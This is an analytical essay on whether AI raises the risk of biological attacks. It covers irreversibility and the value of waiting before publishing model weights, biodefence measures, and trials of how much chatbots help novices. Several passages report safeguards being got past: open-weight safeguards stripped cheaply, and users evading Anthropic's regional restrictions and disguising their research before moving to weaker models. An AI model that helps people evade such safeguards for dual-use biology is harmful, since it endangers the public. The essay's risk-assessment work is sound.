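Smallpox is the only contagious human disease that people have eradicated. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the American research institute RAND, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that it killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century alone. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not begin its intensified eradication campaign until 1967, and the last natural case came ten years later. The campaign had unusual advantages. The virus infected only humans, so no animal could reintroduce it, and nearly every patient had a visible rash, which let health workers find cases and vaccinate the people around them.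 A disease that spreads before symptoms appear would be much harder to trace.

After smallpox was eradicated, people became vulnerable to it again because countries stopped routine vaccination. Most people under about 45 have never had the vaccine and would depend on stockpiles if the virus returned. The research that scientists published about smallpox also still exists.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine was quick. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on a design two days later. Britain gave the first authorised dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 8 December. By then, governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Most of those eleven months went on trials and manufacturing, which AI can shorten less easily than design. The vaccines made the disease much less deadly, but the virus still circulates.

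Software is easier to repair because copies of a program are identical. A company that finds a flaw can write one patch and send it to every affected machine, though owners still have to install it. Microsoft issued a patch two months before the WannaCry worm began using the flaw in May 2017, and the worm still hit more than 200,000 computers. Owners with backups could at least wipe their machines and restore the data, but medicine has no equivalent.

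Nuclear contamination lasts far longer than most epidemics. Radioactive caesium loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so roughly 40% of the caesium that the Chernobyl reactor released in 1986 remains, and much of the land around the plant is still closed. But caesium does not multiply, and people can map it, remove contaminated soil, or move away.

Other hazards are harder to reverse in some respects, but a biological release is unusual because it can spread faster than a remedy can be delivered. Cases of a contagious disease can double within days without further help from the attacker, while the remedy has to be given individually to millions or billions of people over months.

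Published knowledge can't be withdrawn in any field, including the physics of nuclear weapons. This matters here because AI developers choose what to publish. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards, close an account or switch the model off. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer loses that control on release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra explains that her team evaluated several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to the leading models. The team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and easy.

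Even if a model is hosted instead of having its weights published, the developer cannot take back weights that a thief has copied or answers that users have saved. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make that step permanently easier, but the attacker would still have to complete the others.

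### What irreversibility means in law and economics

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two separate reasons for extra precaution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he argues, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later, when they know more. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it. A pandemic would qualify under both principles, but they support different policies. The second, for example, would justify vaccine stockpiles even if every decision about AI were easy to reverse.

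Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, so the term "irreversible" needs limits. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who spends the afternoon playing tennis and never gets the working hours back, then sets out two narrower meanings. The economic meaning concerns flexibility. When information is missing, it is worth spending something to be able to change course once it arrives. The ethical meaning concerns things that differ in kind from whatever might replace them, such as an extinct species. These things need not be infinitely valuable, but money doesn't make up for losing them.

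Human deaths are irreversible mainly in the ethical sense, and published model weights mainly in the economic sense. Only the economic sense gives a regulator a direct reason to spend more on precautions. According to Sunstein, the ethical sense doesn't imply any particular policy, only a certain way of thinking about the loss.

Existing law gives modest weight to irreversibility. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss a project's "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources", and courts have required them to do so before making the commitment. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments are not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where damage may be serious or irreversible. Neither text forbids irreversible decisions. The American rule is mostly about timing, and it applies easily to AI. A developer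 should test a model for biological misuse before publishing its weights, because a bad result afterwards would come too late to change the decision.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the economic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. If development is permanent and better information is coming, comparing only today's expected benefits makes development look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of being able to act on that information. This is true even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk.

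The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit in its first year and 100 in later years, but has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that does 1,000 units of harm. The developer can publish the weights now, or wait a year to find out whether they are safe and publish only if they are.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
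|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, permanently | 110 | −890 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Publish now, able to revoke after a year | 110 | −90 | 100 |

Waiting gives up 10 units in the first year, along with the later benefits that a dangerous model would also have brought, but it avoids an expected loss of 50. In the last row, the developer can take the model back after a year, when a dangerous one has done only 100 units of damage. Publishing at once is then the best choice, even though the chance of danger is the same. The case for waiting therefore depends on the release being permanent as well as on the size of the risk.

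Whether to wait also depends on the probability of danger, p. Publishing now is worth 110 − 1,000p and waiting is worth 100 − 100p, so waiting is better only when p is above 1/90, or about 1.1%. Below that, the developer should publish at once, even though the decision is irreversible and the possible loss is ten times the benefit of publishing later.

Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something from it. The example optimistically assumes that a year of testing will establish whether the model is dangerous. If tests caught only a share q of dangerous models and never wrongly flagged a safe one, waiting would be worth 95 − 45(1 − q). With useless tests, it would be worth 50, which is less than publishing immediately. Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 22% of dangerous models. That threshold is low, but a developer who delays without a plan for learning more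 may not meet it.

The 5% should also include only the danger this release adds. If people can already download models of similar ability, as RAND's evaluation suggests they often can, withholding one more set of weights prevents less harm. The argument is therefore strongest for a model clearly more dangerous than anything already public.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recommends limited rules for now, while governments learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. Waiting makes sense for rules that a legislature can tighten later. It doesn't justify publishing dangerous model weights in the meantime, because no later law could bring them back.

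### Whether attack outpaces defence

Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, that attack and defence are unequal in biology because an agent spreads rapidly on its own, while defenders have to detect the outbreak, vaccinate people and treat the sick. Better technology on both sides would not necessarily help, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

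RAND's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* also concludes that biology currently favours the attacker. It finds that defenders have one advantage, access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and equipment than any terrorist group and can share their findings openly, while attackers have to work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode this advantage.

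A balance of this sort can shift as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a small army cannot cover a long border, so when both sides grow a little, the invader gains more because it can choose where to cross. Once the defender has enough troops for the whole border, further growth on both sides lets it close the remaining gaps.

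A simplified calculation shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. That is 9 flaws if each side finds 10%, 25 if each finds half, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. An AI system that kept making both sides better at searching would therefore give attackers more usable flaws at first, but eventually leave them with fewer.

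The defender in this calculation can fix any weakness it finds, but in biology the fix takes separate work. Knowing that nobody is immune to a virus doesn't protect people until a vaccine has been developed and they have taken it. More investment will favour biological defence only if defenders can protect people against most of the agents an attacker might use.

A researcher who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses move between species gives some grounds for hope in an essay for War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The essay argues, as the National Academies committee did, that current AI tools cannot invent a virus from nothing. In the Stanford experiment with viruses that infect bacteria, every working design was at least 92% identical to an existing virus. The essay concludes that defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of viruses that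 scientists already know, much as it would without AI.

That would leave fewer threats to defend against, but still too many to cover with a separate vaccine for each virus. The same author believes AI already helps moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses, and a vaccine for the original virus may not protect against the altered one. Amodei's argument is convincing for defences that can't begin until someone has identified the agent, but much weaker for defences that work on any airborne agent and are in place before the attack.

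### Detection, clean air and respirators

Clean water and sewers nearly ended waterborne epidemics in rich countries without the need for a cure for each disease. *The Four Pillars*, a forum post on countering catastrophic biological risks, points out that respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in those countries, while other routes of infection have largely closed. On this view, part of the weakness is shared indoor air, which is easier to change than people's immune systems.

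In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) worked out what the United States would need in order to hold out until vaccines or drugs arrived. They considered three pathogens close to the worst case: one that is lethal and spreads very fast, one that infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, and one that can multiply and persist in the environment.

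To detect a disease that spreads unnoticed, the study proposes metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. In its example, sequencers would read 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports, and another 16 million longer fragments from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

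Exponential growth makes an outbreak dangerous and early detection valuable. If each case infects two other people five days later, new cases grow 64-fold in 30 days, so an authority that notices the outbreak a month sooner faces one sixty-fourth as many new cases. Detection doesn't stop an outbreak by itself, though, and if officials spent a month debating the warning, new cases would grow 64-fold in the meantime.

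To protect against the fast disease, Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable rubber-like half-masks with replaceable filters for all essential workers. *The Four Pillars* estimates that each mask costs $20 to $80 and has a protection factor of roughly 100 to more than 1,000, compared with less than 10 for a surgical mask. On the usual scale for respirators, a factor of 100 means that the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the harmful particles in the air. Masks for 50 million workers would cost $1 billion to $4 billion, excluding storage and spare filters.

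The study also calls for equipment that cleans the air in vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour. In a room where the air mixes well, this removes about 92% of the particles already in the air within an hour. People in the room keep producing new particles, so cleaning the air lowers the risk of infection but doesn't eliminate it.

Measures that are each too weak to stop an epidemic can stop it together, because their effects multiply. If a disease had a reproduction number, R, of 2 and masks prevented 30% of infections, R would fall to 1.4 and the epidemic would keep growing. If cleaner air independently prevented 30% of the remaining infections, R would fall to 0.98 (2 × 0.7 × 0.7) and the epidemic would slowly die out.

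Even when R stays above 1, slower growth leaves more time to develop vaccines and treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If each generation of infections takes five days, an unchecked outbreak would grow about a million-fold in that time at an R of 2, but only about sevenfold at an R of 1.1. Even if the world met this very ambitious target, the vaccine would come too late against a fast outbreak unless something else had slowed the spread.

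AI may speed up some of this work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, new treatments and tracing the source of an attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defence is plausible, but they assumed that governments would act swiftly and the public would widely comply. Neither happened reliably during COVID-19. Air cleaning depends less on public compliance than masks do, because it also protects people who refuse to cooperate. For agents that persist in the environment, they recommend building and testing prototypes of filtered shelters, so protection against such agents is still at an early stage.

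### RAND's nine-part strategy

Physical defences limit the damage after a release. In August 2026, RAND published a strategy that also aims to prevent one, with nine measures against attacks planned or carried out with the help of AI. The strategy is meant for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. In its announcement, RAND (2026) divides the measures into four groups.

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
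|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; access for vetted users to sensitive systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning; tracing who was responsible; rapid response to outbreaks |

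Six of the nine act mainly before anything has been released, which fits RAND's view that the attacker has the advantage afterwards.

The strategy uses several barriers because any one of them can fail. If four independent barriers each stopped half of all attempts, only one attempt in 16 would get past them all. But real barriers are rarely independent. A state with its own laboratories, suppliers and AI models could avoid both the safeguards on commercial chatbots and the checks on customers. Guerra acknowledges in RAND's interview that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

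For states and well-funded groups, the strategy therefore depends more on detection and deterrence. Activity that looks innocent to one company may form a worrying pattern when several compare their records. But no single organisation can build a system for comparing these records, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Such a system would also collect information about many honest scientists, and somebody would have to decide who may see it.

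Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) highlights the idea that public health preparedness is itself a deterrent. An attacker has less reason to try if hospitals and health agencies are likely to contain the outbreak, and a government has less reason if investigators are likely to trace it. Tracing should matter most to states, which have territory and leaders to protect. It would do little to discourage a sect that welcomes mass death, but quick containment might, since it would prevent the deaths the sect wanted.

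RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several will be less effective if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds have "not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still time to build the slower defences, and whether anyone does so is one way to judge the temporary restrictions on AI.

### Lives lost to delay

Waiting can cause irreversible losses, because the people who would have benefited in the meantime cannot get that time back. Sunstein gives the example of a government that delays drilling in Alaska for five years, which leaves people without the oil they would have had in those years. The loss is far graver when a medical treatment is delayed, because a patient who dies a year before it arrives cannot be brought back, any more than the victim of an attack can.

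There is already some evidence of the benefits at stake. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios, the company does not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model, because they could also help someone do dangerous work. The War on the Rocks essay predicts that AI biology tools will produce cures before they cause harm, and argues that anyone who proposes to restrain them must weigh those cures.

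A rough calculation shows how strong the objection can be. The hypothetical attack in the previous section had an expected toll of 20,000 deaths a year, so a restriction that cut the chance of such an attack by a tenth would save an average of 2,000 lives a year. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If the restriction delayed for one year a drug that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, more than 10,000 people would die because of the delay, about as many as the restriction would save in five years.

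The waiting example leads to the same conclusion in different units. It assumed a first-year benefit of only 10. If that benefit had been above 45, publishing at once would have been better, with the same 5% chance of disaster. People who cite irreversibility to justify delay therefore need to estimate what would be lost by waiting, and they often don't.

The objection is weaker when restrictions are narrow. Developing tuberculosis treatments rarely requires letting anyone ask a public chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Guerra, who trained as a cancer biologist, argues in RAND's interview for managed access rather than blanket bans. She cites human genome data, which many researchers can use after an approval process that protects the people it came from. Approval takes time and tends to favour scientists at well-known institutions, so managed access would still cause some delay.

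The objection barely applies to disease surveillance, clean air and respirators. These measures don't restrict what researchers can access, and they would also save lives in ordinary flu seasons, although the money spent on them could have gone to other kinds of medicine.

Choosing how to release a model is a middle option between those defences and a ban. A company that opens a powerful biology model to more scientists on its own servers can close access again if it sees signs of misuse, as with the revocable release in the example. It can therefore justify opening access this way sooner, and on weaker evidence of safety, than publishing the weights.

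## Whether AI makes a biological attack more likely

A restriction on AI can prevent only the attacks that AI would have caused or helped to succeed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an attack would kill 20 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If AI adds nothing to that chance, a perfect filter on every chatbot would save nobody. If AI has tripled the chance to 3 in 1,000, the filter could save an average of up to 40,000 lives a year. The attack is equally severe in both cases, so a government can't decide whether to regulate AI based on severity alone.

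Researchers cannot run experiments on real attacks, so they have tested parts of the problem: how well models answer difficult virology questions, and whether people who use a model write better attack plans or do better in a laboratory. Models have improved very quickly at answering questions, but the evidence that they help untrained people with laboratory work is much weaker.

### From knowing to doing

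*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack as a chain of steps from malicious intent, through designing, producing and testing a living agent, to releasing it. An attacker must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. For example, a novice with a 90% chance of finding the right information, a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory would have an overall chance of 0.45%. A chatbot that made finding the information certain would raise this only to 0.5%, but one that raised the laboratory figure to 5% would raise it to 2.25%. Help therefore matters most at the steps where people usually fail, and search engines already provide much of the information.

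Sceptics expect people to fail in the laboratory because the work depends on tacit knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the slight visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the parts of a protocol that nobody writes down. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) distinguish manual skill from other kinds of tacit knowledge. They suspect that sceptics overrate manual skill, since expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles.

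Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, gave Transformer another reason for doubt. He suggested that people call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and keep them in mind, whereas a language model can keep track of that many. If he is right, a chatbot could supply part of what a novice lacks, though it couldn't keep the novice's samples free of contamination.

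Anthropic also argues that materials are becoming less of an obstacle. Made-to-order DNA costs less than it did, suppliers sell standard kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. Roughly a decade ago, scientists recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA that cost about $100,000, according to Transformer. Such work has since become cheaper and technically easier, enikos.gr reports.

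The horsepox scientists, however, already had a laboratory and knew how to use it. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Falling prices therefore help a trained person more than a beginner. They also make know-how relatively more valuable, because an attacker who can afford the materials may lack only the know-how, which a chatbot might provide.

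### Attack plans on paper

The first public test was a 2023 class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how somebody might cause a pandemic. The organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" to people with little laboratory training. But the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with only a search engine.

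A 2024 RAND study added a comparison group. RAND recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models, and randomly gave some teams the internet alone and others the internet and a model. Each team planned a biological attack, and assessors scored the plans. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 undergraduates. It found at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant.

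Peppin and colleagues reviewed these studies in late 2024 and concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in most of the exercises that compared a model with the internet, and that no study had linked better information to success at later steps in an attack. Several of the reviewers worked for AI developers, which had an interest in a reassuring answer, but their criticisms of the methods are fair. Their conclusion about risk is harder to accept, because small studies that find no significant difference can't establish that there is none. It also applied only to the models of 2024.

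By 2025 the planning results had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

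Ho and Berg explain that outsiders can conclude little from that result because Anthropic has not published the marking scheme, perhaps with good reason. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of the internet group, which it put at 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, which no model could reach if scores stop at 100%. Ho and Berg also note that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result obliges them to add safeguards. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, since nobody could rule out the danger.

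The change from RAND's result to Anthropic's probably reflects better models, though the two exercises also used different tasks and marking. Either way, writing a plan is close to what a language model does best. It requires no equipment, and a mistake loses a few marks rather than wasting a month's work, as it could in a laboratory.

### Questions that used to need a virologist

The most quoted score in this debate comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks what to do about it. The question writers tried to draw on practical experience and avoid anything a reader could look up. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, while the best model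 in the original study scored 43.8%. Transformer reports that this model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of the experts. Anthropic's models went from below the expert average to well above it within a year.

This test measures how well someone diagnoses a problem from a description, which is useful in a laboratory but is only part of the work. Virologists who score 22% on it can still do their jobs, because they can repeat a failed experiment, change one thing at a time or ask a colleague. Ho and Berg conclude that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret.

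Testing a model alone also leaves out the person using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The novices got about 5% right with only the internet and over 17% right with language models, which also helped them match or beat human experts on several sets of questions. On a coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The exception was a set of long written answers about virology, on which novices scored 0.534 with a model and 0.582 without one.

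The paper's headline figure is that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for one. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which fits the reported result. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half. That is still a large gain, and the interval is far enough above 1 that chance is not a plausible explanation.

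In an exercise like this, a novice can paste the researchers' expertly written question into a chatbot and copy out the answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask.

### Novices in the laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people had claimed. The trial was very weak evidence for this, because it had only eight participants and the tasks were easy.

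*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

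The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

Other measures slightly favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, though it was one of many comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

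Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). Under the model, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

The results complicate the usual account of tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and visual judgment, yet more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to do it. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants had to work out which fragments and reagents to use, and the models often got these choices wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that novices learned the manual parts better by watching. Participants with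 AI also didn't make full use of the models, and four in ten never uploaded a picture. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The result may soon be outdated if the models' main failure was analytical. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer analytical errors. A lack of manual skill would be harder for a better model to fix.

### What a null result shows

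Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If AI had helped that much, around 31 people in the AI group would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the effect. Only four finished, which is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 made this kind of work easy for beginners.

The trial is poor evidence against a smaller effect. With so few successes in either group, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. For the core tasks, the data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

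The trial also compared two groups, so it measured the difference AI made, not how hard an attack would be. If 60% of both groups had finished, the trial would still have found no difference between them, but the result would have been much more alarming.

Some features of the design made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anybody to combine the steps into a single project. Other features made it harder. Participants had 156 hours, split into 39 four-hour sessions, and could not study between sessions or ask another person for help. A determined attacker might spend years on the work, and might recruit somebody with training.

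The main limitation of this result is its age. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a model released in 2026, so the best evidence on the most important question is more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

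### From test scores to deaths per year

Even with a clear trial result, a government wouldn't know how many lives were at stake. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and later a senior author on the laboratory trial, tried to convert this kind of result into a number of lives in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. He leaves out states, and attacks with agents such as anthrax.

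His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people in a given group, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the police and other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. He puts the chance of an epidemic at 20% and the number of deaths at 2.5 million. The table gives the size of each group, which stays the same. It also shows how the share who could make a virus and the share who would try would change if AI becomes a good laboratory coach and a good adviser on planning.

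| Group | People | Could make a virus: now, then with AI | Would try each year, per million able: now, then with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, then 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Multiplying the central figures across the rows gives about one attempt every 60 years today and one every five years with AI, before allowing for people who would be caught. Biologists with PhDs account for just over half of the attempts today, but with AI, about 70% would come from science and engineering graduates. In this model, most of the added risk comes from AI giving a very large group a skill that only a small group now has.

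Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1%, and the expected toll from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). These tolls are lower than the product of the central values because they come from simulations over wide ranges. Six specialists and five expert forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar figures, with a median of 8,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario. All the estimates are for a world without further safeguards.

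The added risk depends on whether AI reaches the level Righetti describes. He defines the laboratory threshold as a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus. Hong and colleagues tested an easier set of tasks and found no increase. But the interval around their result extends to a success rate of about 17%, which is 2.6 times the internet group's rate and nearly 11 percentage points higher. Their trial therefore makes it unlikely, though still possible, that the models of mid-2025 had crossed Righetti's threshold.

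A smaller uplift would cause far fewer deaths. The trial's pooled model estimated AI's effect on the core tasks at 1.32 times. If AI raised every group's laboratory success by that factor and changed nothing else, Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year would become about 2,600. The difference between 600 and 12,000 extra deaths comes almost entirely from assumptions that nobody has been able to check, including how many capable people want to cause an epidemic.

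In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and well protected and governments made DNA sellers screen their orders. The survey covered accidents and state programmes as well as terrorism, so its figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's.

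Forecasters have underestimated what AI models could answer and overestimated what novices could do with the answers. Most people in the survey expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the virologists, but SecureBio's results suggested that o3 had already done so by April 2025. For the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which was too optimistic about what novices could do with AI's help. The 1.5% estimate links a test score to an epidemic, so it also depends on a judgement about what people can do with a model's answers, which the later forecast got wrong.

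### Two readings of the same year

In 2025 the National Academies and RAND gave American policymakers very different impressions of how urgent the problem was. The Academies' committee was fairly reassuring in March because it had found that no design tool could create a new virus from scratch.

A few months later, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued for RAND that existing assessments understated the danger. In Chan and colleagues' summary, they argued that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think, and that frontier models can already accurately guide a user through recovering a known, live virus. Brent and McKelvey also cited untrained people who had mastered difficult technical work alone, including the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011.

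Brent and McKelvey were largely answering a different question from the committee's. They examined chat models and a virus that already exists, whereas the committee had assessed design tools, so both judgements could be correct.

The committee's main disagreement with Brent and McKelvey was about laboratory work, which the committee treated as a separate obstacle and they treated largely as a set of instructions that text can convey. The later trial supports the committee's view, at least for novices, because nearly all participants failed despite having newer models than the ones RAND tested. The trial doesn't show that the models' information was useless, since experts who know what to ask can get accurate guidance from a model that leaves a beginner with the wrong reagents.

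RAND's two studies are consistent because they addressed different questions. The 2024 exercise tested whether the models of the time helped people write better plans, and the 2025 paper tested whether newer models could give correct instructions. An institution can reasonably change how concerned it is when the models change, though the 2025 paper did not measure uplift by comparing people with and without AI.

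### Suspicious users and skilled ones

Records of real use could in principle settle questions that trials can't. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are the most detailed public examples. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, they concerned how viruses spread and escape immunity, bird flu in mammals, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two kinds of work on toxins. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about study plans, data and writing. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this person from its more capable models, so the researcher continued the work on weaker ones.

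A scientist who sends thousands of messages presumably finds the answers useful. But nobody knows what the same scientist would have achieved without Claude, so the cases lack a comparison, as did the first student exercise in 2023. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company calls the cases evidence of what its models can do, but accepts that they don't show that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon.

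The users' secrecy may suggest bad intent, but it has other possible explanations. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has an ordinary reason to hide their location. Disguising the purpose is more worrying, although someone whose legitimate questions had been blocked might do that too.

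Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents only the most notable activity the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven kinds of harm. Its five biological cases therefore can't show whether such use is common or growing, but they do establish that trained people bring dangerous dual-use work to chat models, which the novice trials could not have revealed.

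Drew Endy thinks chatbots have changed the risk little so far, which fits the laboratory evidence on novices, but he expects that this could change as models built for biological research improve. Successful attacks are too rare to show whether he is right. Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins points out in the enikos.gr article that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too difficult. Better technical help would matter a great deal if difficulty stopped most would-be attackers, but much less if hardly anyone wants to use such a weapon. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, and almost none of the recipients ever attack anyone.

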